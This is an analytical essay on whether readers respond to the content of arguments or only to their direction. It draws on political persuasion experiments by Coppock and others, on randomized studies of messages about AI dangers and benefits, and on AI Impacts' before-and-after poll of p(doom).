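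The difference could also come from Paul's party label, since the op-ed identifies him as a Republican from Kentucky. Coppock argues that most of the op-ed's effect comes from its reasons, because Paul was contrasting his plan with those of rival Republicans. But the label could still have raised support among Republicans and limited the increase among Democrats. Unequal changes also don't show that readers were irrational, because under Bayes' rule people with different starting beliefs usually update by different amounts.

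The flat tax op-ed was one of five arguing for libertarian positions that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, and its effect differed the most by party. Online, the average effect of the five op-eds was 0.88 points among Republicans and 0.58 among Democrats. Differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents were statistically significant for the flat tax op-ed and, barely, for one on the rail company Amtrak, but not for those on climate change, veterans' health care and Wall Street.

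So "parallel" accurately describes the direction of these effects but overstates how similar they are in size. The evidence that an argument can persuade members of the other party is stronger than the evidence that it leaves the distance between the parties unchanged.

### Did readers respond to the subject?

The op-ed study also offers some evidence on whether readers respond to content. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave each participant at most one op-ed but asked everyone about all five subjects. All five op-eds argued for libertarian positions, so if reading one just made people more libertarian, or more agreeable, their views should have shifted on several subjects at once.

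The op-eds mostly changed opinion only on their own subjects. In the online sample of 3,571 people, each op-ed moved opinion on its subject by between 0.43 and 0.92 points on a 7-point scale. Of the 20 effects on other subjects, only two were statistically significant, and both were about 0.2 points. One of the two was a shift away from the libertarian position, as readers of the Wall Street op-ed became more confident in the Department of Veterans Affairs.

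The results among professionals were similar but weaker. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, another list of corrections, gives their average effect as 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 online. Both averages are well above the tenth of a standard deviation that Coppock treats as typical. Of the 12 effects on other subjects among professionals, one was significant. The op-ed on veterans' health care lowered online readers' confidence in the department by about three quarters of a point but had almost no effect on professionals, perhaps because they had already heard its arguments.

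This rules out the crudest kind of direction following, in which any text with a libertarian slant makes people more libertarian about everything, but it doesn't rule out a subtler kind. A reader who noticed only that Paul's op-ed supported a flat tax, and skipped his reasons, would also change their view on the flat tax and nothing else. Coppock and his coauthors used real, unaltered op-eds, so they concede that they cannot tell which feature of a text changed people's minds. They take the lack of change in views on other subjects as a sign that people "read, understood, and were persuaded by the arguments", but it can only be a sign that people identified the subject.

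The capital punishment experiment goes a little further because it separates a belief from the policy it might support. The reports dealt only with whether executions reduce crime. Opponents changed their minds about that as much as supporters did, but their support for the death penalty moved only a third as far. This makes sense if many opponents object to executions for reasons other than deterrence. Readers who merely leaned toward the report's side would have had no reason to treat the two questions differently. However, opponents who started near the bottom of the support scale may simply have stayed there, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

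### When people get both sides

The op-eds all argued in one direction, so they cannot show whether opposing messages are equally persuasive. The experiments on capital punishment and the minimum wage can partly show this, because some participants got two messages for one side, some got two for the other, and some got one for each side.

The effects of reports on capital punishment depended on whether the reader supported it. Guess and Coppock's estimates imply that, compared with two inconclusive reports, two favorable reports raised supporters' belief in deterrence by about 0.5 points and two unfavorable ones lowered it by a similar amount, about 0.4. Among opponents, the favorable reports raised the belief by about 0.9 points and the unfavorable ones lowered it by only 0.1. Opponents who read inconclusive reports already averaged about 2.2 on a scale that starts at 1, so their belief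 had little room to fall, and the difference doesn't show that the favorable reports were better.

For the minimum wage, the results depend on which question was asked. The averages below compare the other groups with a small group of 93 people who watched neutral videos about legal requirements.

| Videos watched | Preferred hourly wage | Support for an increase (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Two in favor | +$1.70 | +0.25 |
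| Two against | −$0.56 | −0.57 |
| One of each | +$0.40 | −0.33 |

The videos in favor look about three times as powerful as the videos against when measured by the wage people chose, but only about half as powerful when measured by whether people wanted an increase. Guess and Coppock warn that some of the videos mentioned particular wages, which may have put a number in people's heads. If so, part of the effect on the wage people chose has little to do with the quality of the arguments.

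People who saw both sides ended up fairly close to people who saw neither, and the remaining differences in the bottom row could be due to chance, so the two sides roughly cancelled out. This result fits both content tracking and direction following.

Coppock's book includes two more experiments with two-sided messages. Dennis Chong and James Druckman first published the one on the Patriot Act in 2010, and Michael Hiscox published the one on free trade in 2006. Coppock found no backlash in either.

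### Objections from other political scientists

Coppock set up the 2023 discussion but stayed out of it, so the replies to the critics came from other members of the panel.

Diana Mutz asked why the book is hopeful about consensus if everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount. People who disagree would then go on disagreeing, which Druckman accepted. Andrew Little thought the outlook might be even worse, because the experiments show everyone the same message, while in ordinary life people see different messages and may drift apart. Little also noted that the classical results on shared evidence bringing people together apply to beliefs about facts. Druckman agreed that shared evidence could produce consensus on a fact but not on a policy, where people's values differ.

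Coppock shows that arguments can persuade opponents a little, but this doesn't mean that enough argument would bring everyone to the same view.

A second objection was that the experiments leave out most of politics. Eunji Kim said that most persuasive messages in today's media come with group cues, which Coppock deliberately sets aside. Sides shared a Gallup chart showing that the parties had moved apart on many issues and closer together on only a few, mainly gay rights and marijuana. He wondered whether this kind of research was still making progress. He added that experiments in natural settings probably produce smaller effects than surveys that make people read a message.

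Little saw no contradiction between the chart and the book, since Democrats and Republicans could each be responding sensibly to different information. He also suggested that group cues have a limited effect, because people have little more to learn from them once they know where their party stands, but can always encounter new arguments. Druckman cited a 2023 study by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, who concluded that partisans remain just as receptive to a persuasive message when their party's leader takes the opposite position. The study is good evidence against the claim that party cues keep arguments from persuading people, but it is less relevant to Sides's complaint about how often people encounter arguments at all.

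More recent evidence suggests that opinions can also diverge without any new information. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) ran an online experiment with a representative sample of 12,960 Americans. They drew people's attention to an economic or cultural conflict without giving them news about it, and disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8% to 35%. They attribute this to people identifying with the groups in conflict and adopting an exaggerated version of what those groups believe. A widening gap in a poll could therefore come from such a reminder rather than a backlash against anyone's arguments.

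The third objection concerned motivated reasoning. Druckman noted that Coppock neither measured people's motives nor tried to change them, and did not study how people look for information. The experiments can show only a lack of backlash. Little went further and argued that it was a mistake to link motivated reasoning to backlash at all. In the models Little has worked on, people who want to protect a belief usually discount unwelcome evidence, so they still move toward it, but by less than they should. On this view, motivated reasoning could be one reason that people who see the same evidence fail to converge.

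If Little is right, motivated reasoning could produce a pattern much like the flat-tax result, in which both parties moved toward the op-ed and the less sympathetic party moved about half as far. Differences in prior beliefs or the effect of Paul's party label could also produce that pattern. A small positive effect on everyone therefore does not rule out motivated reasoning, and Druckman notes that Coppock does not claim it never happens.

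### Can researchers produce backlash if they try?

The experiments so far used topics the researchers chose, in calm surveys. A critic could say that people defend what they care about most, and only when someone attacks it. In 2018, Guess and Coppock speculated that evidence might push people apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other. Coppock had already tried to create such conditions in a chapter of his 2016 dissertation. He randomly assigned some participants to a contentious setting before giving them information on global warming, and those participants still moved toward the evidence.

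Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, ran a more demanding test. They asked participants which political issues mattered most to them and where they stood, then used the language model GPT-3 to write counterarguments to those positions. This addresses a gap in the earlier work, since someone who reads an op-ed on Amtrak may never have thought much about Amtrak.

*The Fairest Test*, a first-person account of the project, reports that mild counterarguments made people less certain of their views, even on issues they cared about deeply, while vitriolic ones made them more committed. Coppock found no such backlash in any of his 23 experiments, but this result shows that the weak form of the hypothesis has exceptions.

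This exception is fairly narrow, and in one way it supports Coppock's case. Caring about an issue was not enough to cause backlash without hostility, because polite arguments still moved similar readers on similar issues. But the finding fits poorly with a simple account of direction following, since both kinds of message argued against the reader's position and only the polite kind moved readers toward its side. Besides the side a message took, readers responded to how the writer treated them, though not necessarily to how good the reasoning was.

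## Randomized experiments on messages about AI's dangers and benefits

Political experiments usually compare arguments for a policy with arguments against it. The closest experiments on AI mostly compare messages about its dangers with messages about its benefits. Some participants read that AI could end humanity, destroy jobs or waste electricity, and others read that it will improve lives or cut emissions. Both kinds of message can be true, because AI could do a great deal of good for years and then escape human control. None of the experiments pairs a catastrophe argument with a direct rebuttal, but they do show how much a randomly assigned warning raises worry and whether praise is about as persuasive as a warning.

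### Headlines about extinction

Critics of catastrophe arguments often say talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, then recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

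Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines, each with a short lead text. One group saw only headlines about existential risk, another only headlines about immediate harms, and a third only headlines about benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

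The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. They also made it seem somewhat more capable of causing immediate harms.

| Experiment and scale | Change for existential harms | Change for immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.18* |
| June, 1 to 5 | +0.25* | +0.12 |
| June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | +0.14 |

(An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.)

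The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all of them had been false, about three would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for existential harms, measured on a ten-point scale, passed that threshold before the correction but not after it. Relative to its scale, this effect is also smaller than the others, despite the larger number, since 0.31 is about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, while 0.25 is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5.

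These numbers come from asking participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone can think AI capable of ending humanity and still think it very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that the question mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The ten-year question is the closest to p(doom), but there is no figure in the article's text for how the existential headlines changed people's answers to it about existential risk. The best-supported finding is therefore about what people think AI could do, which is weaker than a finding about what they expect it to do.

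A headline also has much less room for reasoning than the written-out arguments in the informal poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, so it can frighten readers without giving them a reason. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation on 1,200 Americans, reports that fear and the message's credibility mattered most for raising people's sense of the risk. Convincing people that regulation would work mattered more than fear for winning their support for it. This second result suggests that readers paid some attention to content, since people who were merely frightened would have no particular reason to care whether regulation would work.

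A message can also make people more worried without getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a reader can accept that AI might end humanity and still be more willing to act on a message about jobs or children.

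### Did the worry spread to other harms?

Headlines about extinction should make readers who respond only to whether a message is alarming or reassuring more worried about every harm from AI, and readers who respond to its content more worried mainly about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were in between. In February, their ratings for immediate harms rose nearly two thirds as much as their ratings for existential harms, and in June about half as much.

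Other questions about immediate harms gave mixed results. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated immediate harms 0.36 points more likely on a ten-point scale, but 0.42 points less significant if they happened. Neither change was statistically significant after correction, although the second came very close, and neither appeared in June.

Worry about extinction rose more than worry about bias and misinformation, which is some evidence that readers respond to what the arguments say. If readers had taken in only that AI is bad, their belief that AI could cause bias and misinformation should have risen about as much as their belief that it could cause extinction. Only one of the rises was significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ. In June, the gap between them was 0.13 points on the five-point scale. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.05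 for the smaller rise, so the gap is probably a little larger than chance would produce.

The gap may also have arisen because participants already thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, so their ratings of immediate harms had less room to rise.

However, we would expect a careful reader's worry about one AI risk to spread to some others. If a headline persuades someone that AI systems are more powerful or harder to control than they had thought, they should probably also think the systems are more capable of spreading misinformation. So the 0.18-point rise in February doesn't show that people were reacting to a headline's overall direction rather than to what it said.

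Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the strength of their arguments, so, as in Coppock's op-ed study, readers may have noticed little more than the subject and the side taken.

### Praise is not a rebuttal

The group that read about AI's benefits could provide a sharper test of whether readers respond to what the arguments say. Suppose people read that AI has designed a new antibiotic. Those who respond only to whether a message favors AI should become less worried about catastrophe. Those who follow the argument about competent agents should stay as worried as they were or become slightly more worried. The antibiotic has no bearing on whether people will work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. If anything, it supports another premise of the argument, that developers will make the systems highly competent.

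A rebuttal disputes a step in the argument for catastrophe, so it gives readers who respond to content a reason to lower their p(doom). Most praise of AI gives no such reason, though a reader could take a long record of benefits as a sign that developers know what they are doing. A small fall in worry after the antibiotic story therefore wouldn't be much evidence that readers ignore content. A fall as large as the rise after a catastrophe headline would be stronger evidence.

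Hoes and Gilardi plot the average ratings of every group in the June experiment, but the text of their article gives no number for the benefit headlines' effect on ratings of existential risk.

An experiment on AI and the environment is a partial substitute. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) analyzed answers from 2,142 Americans, who each read one short text or nothing. The favorable text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. The unfavorable text said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then rated AI's effect on several things from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

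The favorable text raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, but their view of its effect on humanity by only 1.8, which could easily be chance. The unfavorable text changed this broader view more, lowering it by 10.5 points.

Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the texts' effects differed because the favorable text was about energy efficiency in buildings, while the unfavorable one was about AI technologies in general, with ChatGPT as the example. This explanation is simpler than supposing that bad news about AI spreads and good news doesn't. The answers to their other questions mostly fit it. The favorable text made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats but did not change how much they expected to use chatbots. The unfavorable text lowered expected chatbot use by 9.3 points and had no detectable effect on preferences between thermostats. If people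 had become more or less favorable toward AI in general, each text should have affected answers about both products.

However, reading the favorable text also raised people's stated likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription by 8 points, although the text had nothing to do with chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues think consumers may partly treat different technologies as one category called "AI". If so, part of the effect was a shift in attitudes toward AI in general, which a reader's reasons for liking a thermostat would not explain.

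People who campaign for AI safety also sometimes test their case against messages that praise AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an opposing script that promised improvements in health, food production and the economy. Such a script might persuade someone that AI is worth a large risk without giving them a reason to think the risk is small.

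### Which side persuades more

Messages of danger and benefit can at least show whether people are generally easier to move toward AI or away from it.

In an early experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI in March 2020. One group also read a sentence stating that "some say" AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group instead read a sentence stating that "some say" AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. The researchers then combined participants' answers to questions about developing, funding and banning AI into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

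Average support was 2.50 with neither sentence, 2.59 with the favorable one, 2.41 with the unfavorable one and 2.55 with both. Each sentence alone shifted average support by 0.09 points, in opposite directions, and together they nearly cancelled out. The margin of error for each shift is about 0.12 points, so neither differs reliably from zero, and the sample was too small to establish that the two effects are equal in size. Only the difference between the favorable and unfavorable groups was statistically significant.

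A shift of 0.09 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which Coppock calls the typical effect of political messages in his experiments. Yet the sentences contain no reasons, only claims attributed to unnamed people. If the estimates are right, people need very little reasoning to move about as far as many do after a proper argument. That would favor direction following, but the evidence is weak because the true effects might be zero.

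Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who got the unfavorable sentence with pictures of hostile AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and highest (2.70) among those who got the favorable sentence with pictures of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but they changed the effect of the sentences. A picture of a film robot is not a reason to expect human extinction, so this is a small sign that something other than reasoning contributed to the messages' effect.

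Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either no statement or an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

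The table compares effects from the three experiments with a control group that read no message. Those marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Question | Favorable message | Unfavorable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Support for AI (0 to 4) | +0.09 (n.s.) | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 |
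| Brodeur and colleagues | Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling (−100 to 100) | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies (−100 to 100) | −4.2 (n.s.) | +5.4 |
| Battiston and colleagues | Politicians should intervene (share saying yes) | −2.6 percentage points | +6.7 percentage points |

In every row, the two messages moved people in opposite directions, but not always by similar amounts. The unfavorable text had the larger effect when Brodeur and colleagues asked about the environment, and the favorable text had more than twice the effect of the unfavorable one when they asked about subsidies. The subsidy was for energy efficiency in buildings, which the favorable text praised. Which side is more persuasive depends on how closely the question matches the text, much as it depended on the question in Guess and Coppock's minimum wage experiment.

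Comparing the two speeches may understate the effect of optimism. The pessimistic speech seemed two or three times as powerful, but the optimistic politician also promised government action in favor of AI. A participant who agreed with every word might well say that politicians should intervene, which would hide some of the speech's effect. The optimistic speech did quite well on a different measure, raising the share of people who gave a pro-market argument about AI by 8.3 percentage points.

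Readers evidently understood which view each text favored but moved only part of the way toward it. When Brodeur and colleagues asked what effect on the environment the text described, average answers were above 70 for the favorable text and below −70 for the unfavorable one. Readers' own views ended up at about 29 and −21, compared with 8.5 in the control group. Readers might move partway like this whether they were responding to what the arguments said or only to which side the text took.

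The control groups in these studies also make the results hard to interpret. Battiston and colleagues found that all three speeches, even the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by similar amounts. The optimistic speech's content and direction don't explain its effect well. Perhaps spending several minutes thinking about AI and jobs makes people more inclined to endorse policies of any kind. The same could be true of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, since their control group read nothing about AI. Comparing the existential headlines with the benefit headlines would remove much of this problem, because both groups were thinking about AI.

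### Party and prior belief

Only two of these experiments directly tested whether danger and benefit messages affect people of different politics in the same way. Bingaman and colleagues found that Democrats were more favorable to AI than Republicans in 2020, but that responses to the sentences did not differ significantly by party. Battiston and colleagues likewise found no significant differences by political ideology or between the three countries.

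This agrees with Coppock's political experiments, but the first result is weak support. Dividing Bingaman's participants by party leaves perhaps 160 Democrats and 160 Republicans in each group, which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points for the difference between the parties' responses. The effect of either sentence was only 0.09 points, so one party could have moved several times as far as the other without a detectable difference. The sentences' effects did differ significantly by gender and by how often people attended religious services.

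The speeches' effects depended more clearly on prior belief in the larger study. Before showing the speeches, Battiston and colleagues asked participants to write a few lines on how automation and AI were affecting jobs, and used a language model to sort the answers into optimistic, balanced, pessimistic and "don't know". The optimistic speech reduced demand for government action only among people who were initially pessimistic, while the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among those who were initially optimistic.

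So people who disagreed with a speech moved toward its position, while those who already agreed hardly moved. This is the opposite of backlash, and it differs from parallel persuasion because a single speech could bring the two groups closer together. The flat-tax op-ed, by contrast, had a larger effect on the more sympathetic party.

One explanation is that pessimists had already heard the pessimistic politician's points and learned nothing from hearing them again, which would be a sensible response to content. But the measure might produce the same pattern. Battiston and colleagues recorded whether people mentioned job losses when asked to justify their view, so the measure couldn't detect an effect on anyone who would have mentioned them anyway. A direction follower who started out pessimistic might therefore also have shown no increase.

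The answers at least show that readers took in what the speeches said. The pessimistic speech raised the share of participants who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.9. However, participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, so its points were fresh in their minds. They may have repeated those points without judging whether they were true. In a smaller follow-up survey a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views.

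These results are about jobs, where most people can compare a politician's claims with some experience of their own. People with high and low p(doom) may respond differently to an argument about catastrophe. Someone who already expects catastrophe has usually heard the argument. Among people with the same low p(doom), some may have heard it and rejected it, while others may never have come across it and so have much more to learn from it.

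### Full arguments, given to experts

The messages so far have been short and their readers mostly laypeople. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave longer passages to 111 people who worked on or had studied machine learning. Most were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers. Each read one randomly assigned passage. One was a summary of the worries about AI goals by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The comparison passage was a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not discuss existential risk.

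Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. They came to agree slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was statistically significant. The passages' effects also did not differ significantly from one another. Field takes this as a sign that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them.

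The sample was too small to support so strong a conclusion. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage if they were evenly divided. With groups that small, the difference between two groups' average ratings of the "overstated" statement would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Measuring each person's change would reduce that margin, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.28 points, the largest that Hoes and Gilardi found on a five-point scale. The experts could therefore have been just as persuadable as the public without Field detecting it.

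Joy's passage made the design unusually informative because it warns of technological catastrophe but is mostly not about AI. Readers who respond to what a passage says should have changed their views on AI less after reading Joy than after reading Russell, while readers who respond only to which side a passage takes might have changed them just as much. A study with several hundred people per passage could have distinguished between these two kinds of reader.

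Some of the experts' written comments show that they had engaged with what they read. When asked what was least plausible, one complained of the passage's writers, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and argued that if Moore's law continued forever, transistors would eventually be impossibly small. Another saw only drama in the passage and no evidence. The first expert identified a step in the reasoning and gave a reason to reject it, which a rating scale couldn't have shown. But we can't tell from the comment whether the flaw stopped that expert from being persuaded, or whether they looked for one because they disliked the conclusion.

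## Polls taken before and after reading an argument about AI catastrophe

In an informal poll in 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts paired arguments for AI catastrophe with direct rebuttals, which none of the randomized experiments on AI messages did. Most of the people who changed their answers became less worried. When they took the rebuttals out, people who became more worried slightly outnumbered those who became less worried.

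### How the poll worked

Grace and Young had just written their list of ten catastrophe arguments and were curious whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. They recruited about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people, through Positly, a website that finds participants for online studies. AI Impacts published the results that September.

Participants first gave their p(doom), which was how likely they thought it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". Each person then read either one of the ten arguments from the list or a control argument about music. They said whether they understood the argument and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again.

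The average p(doom) was 24% and the median was 11%, so a minority of participants with very high answers pulled the average up. Some of them may have been thinking of something much milder than extinction, since each participant had to decide what "substantially disempowered" meant.

### The reversal

In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed underneath. Participants often called the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their p(doom). This confused Grace and Young, who suspected the counterarguments were the cause and left them out of the second and fourth rounds. In those rounds, participants' p(doom) rose overall.

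| Version | Moved down | Moved up | Stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| Without counterarguments, main round (500 people) | 15% | 20% | 65% |

In the main round, the average p(doom) rose by about 1.3 percentage points after a real argument.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such splits. It ignores people who gave the same answer twice and calculates how often fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the remaining people did. With counterarguments, 28 people moved, and 28 coin flips split 21 to 7 or more unevenly, in either direction, only about 1% of the time, so the fall is fairly hard to attribute to chance. In the main round, 20% and 15% of 500 people are 100 and 75, and a split at least that uneven comes up about 7% of the time, so the rise just misses the usual 5% threshold. Because the 20% and 15% are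 rounded, that probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

Among people who changed their answer, 25% moved up with the counterarguments and 57% without them. That difference is large, but Grace and Young compared separate rounds, which may have differed in other ways. It is therefore weaker evidence that the counterarguments caused the difference than if people had been randomly assigned to the two versions. One sign that the rounds differed in other ways is that 70% of people changed their answer when counterarguments were present, compared with 35% in the main round. A longer text might give people more to react to, but a different way of entering the answer could have had the same effect.

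Another reason for caution is that Grace and Young removed the counterarguments because the first result surprised them, and surprising results from a few dozen people are often partly luck. We would expect a less lopsided split if the first round were repeated unchanged.

### Why rebuttals might do more than cancel an argument

If the counterarguments caused the fall, then reading both a case for worry and a case against it left participants below where they started. Under Bayes' rule, an argument and an equally strong rebuttal should leave a reader's belief unchanged.

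The rebuttals may have been better, but many of them only find fault with an argument and give no reason to think AI is safe. For example, one argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that AI will intensify competition, which can produce results that nobody wants. The only counterargument listed is that it's unclear how AI will affect the many competitive situations in the world. A reader who had never thought about competition should raise their estimate of the risk after the argument and return to their original estimate after the reply, but not go below it.

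A reader who responds to content could still give a lower answer after reading, for at least two reasons. The reply might weaken grounds for worry that they already had. Or they might have expected a stronger case from people who had set out to list arguments for danger, like the judges who became more doubtful when a contestant showed them a six-inch stick. A direction follower could also give a lower answer, because the counterarguments came last.

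A commenter on AI Impacts' blog, who called the reversal "embarrassing (as a human)", proposed following each counterargument with a response. The commenter accepted that this might just flip the result again, but hoped it would mostly cancel the effect of the "mere existence of a counterargument" and leave the effect of the argument itself. This would be a useful experiment if researchers assigned the versions at random. If answers went up, down and up again as each text was added, whatever the texts said, readers would be following the latest text. Comparing the power of the two sides would also require a group that read only the counterarguments.

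### An argument about music

Grace and Young introduced the control, like the other arguments, as "an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. This is close to the ideal test of direction following, which would use a text that takes a side but whose content has no bearing on the conclusion.

The music argument ranked third worst of the eleven arguments at raising p(doom) but third best for compellingness. Grace wrote that it looked much like the other arguments overall and called this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise.

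The compellingness rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question didn't ask how well the argument supported the claim that AI threatens humanity. AI probably will contribute a lot to music, and a participant could sensibly rate the argument highly for supporting that claim. A participant who did so and left their p(doom) unchanged would have understood the argument.

The ranking on p(doom) is more relevant, but very few people read each argument. If Grace and Young divided the main round evenly, each argument had about 45 readers. A typical argument would then have moved nine people up and seven down, and if two of those nine had moved down instead, the small rise would have been a small fall. When two arguments are compared by the share of readers who moved up, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points. Combining all ten real arguments and comparing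 them with the music one reduces the margin only to about 12 points, because the music argument still has only about 45 readers.

The music argument's rank of third worst is therefore weak evidence. Even if all eleven arguments worked equally well, it would have had a 27% chance of landing in the bottom three. The real arguments could also have been several times as effective as the music argument without the difference showing in the poll. The result gives some support to direction following, mainly because the poll found no obvious gap between relevant and irrelevant content, but it can't rule one out.

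### Which arguments raised p(doom) most

The rest of the ranking looks better for content tracking. Besides the control, the arguments Grace and Young considered worst were the following three:

- Developers don't understand how AI systems work inside, and powerful systems that nobody understands could go badly wrong.
- AI will intensify harmful competition.
- AI will have very large effects, and large effects generally bring large risks.

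All three arguments did roughly as badly as Grace and Young thought they should. Six other arguments ranked highest, leaving these three, the control and the argument from expert opinion in the bottom five. If the order were random, the four that Grace and Young thought worst would all land in the bottom five only about 1.5% of the time. That calculation is generous because it assumes they chose those four before seeing the results. Still, direction followers would have no reason to share the researchers' opinion of which arguments were bad.

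The three most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control. In one, AI gives some people enough power to bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. In another, AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. In the third, events become too fast for humans to control. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, including the one about competent non-aligned agents, came next. This order is consistent with the later Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous AI agents. Participants may have found the top three arguments better, or they may have found it easier to worry about something they already partly believed.

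### Why expert opinion came last

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising p(doom), behind even the one about music. This surprised Grace, because people often cite expert opinion in public to justify concern about AI.

A commenter on AI Impacts' blog pointed out that the argument included a figure from experts, who were said to put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Half of all participants had started at 11% or higher. The commenter guessed that people give a higher p(doom) in surveys than they really believe, and then shift it toward the experts' figure. As evidence that people overstate it, the commenter noted that the world would probably look quite different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction.

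If this explanation is right, the message that failed most clearly is also the best sign in the poll that people were reading the arguments. Someone who noticed only that the message argued for danger would have raised their estimate, whereas someone who learned that experts say 5%, and trusted them, should lower an estimate of 20% or raise one of 1%.

But people's answers can also move toward a number they have just seen even if they learn nothing from it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To distinguish anchoring from learning, a researcher could show some people the 5% as an expert estimate and others the same number in an unrelated sentence, such as the share of songs on the radio that are covers. If people are learning from experts, only the first group should move. Dividing participants by their starting answer would also help, because both explanations predict that people who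 start below 5% should move up.

### Sliders, buttons and random changes

Participants entered their p(doom) in a text box, on a slider or by pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. The format affected both their initial estimates and how often they changed them.

People gave substantially lower starting estimates when they answered with buttons. Young attributes this to the "less than 1%" and "1–5%" buttons making low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. If changing the response format can shift estimates this much, many participants probably had no settled p(doom) before taking the survey.

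With the slider, people changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace suggests it is hard to hit the same number twice without remembering it, so someone who goes from 11% to 13% may not have changed their mind. She was more surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box, because buttons record a change only when someone's estimate moves into a different range.

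Such random changes should go up about as often as down, so they can't easily explain a split of 21 to 7. But they make the main round hard to interpret, because two different accounts would produce the same totals. Perhaps 15% of participants moved up and 15% moved down at random, and the argument persuaded only another 5%. Or perhaps the argument persuaded 20% and moved 15% in the opposite direction, which would be substantial backlash.

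The average rise of 1.3 points also depends on how Grace and Young converted each button's range into a single number. They used roughly the geometric mean, about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. Someone who went from 4% to 6% would therefore count as rising nine points, while someone who went from 6% to 24% would count as not moving. The whole rise could also come from eight of the roughly 455 readers of real arguments jumping from 10% to 90%.

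Asking the same question twice is probably not the cause of these problems. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested that practice by repeating six political science experiments with 13,163 American adults. They randomly varied whether people answered the main question both before and after the message or only afterwards. Asking twice made the measured effects slightly smaller but much more precise, and Jordan and colleagues recommend it for most purposes.

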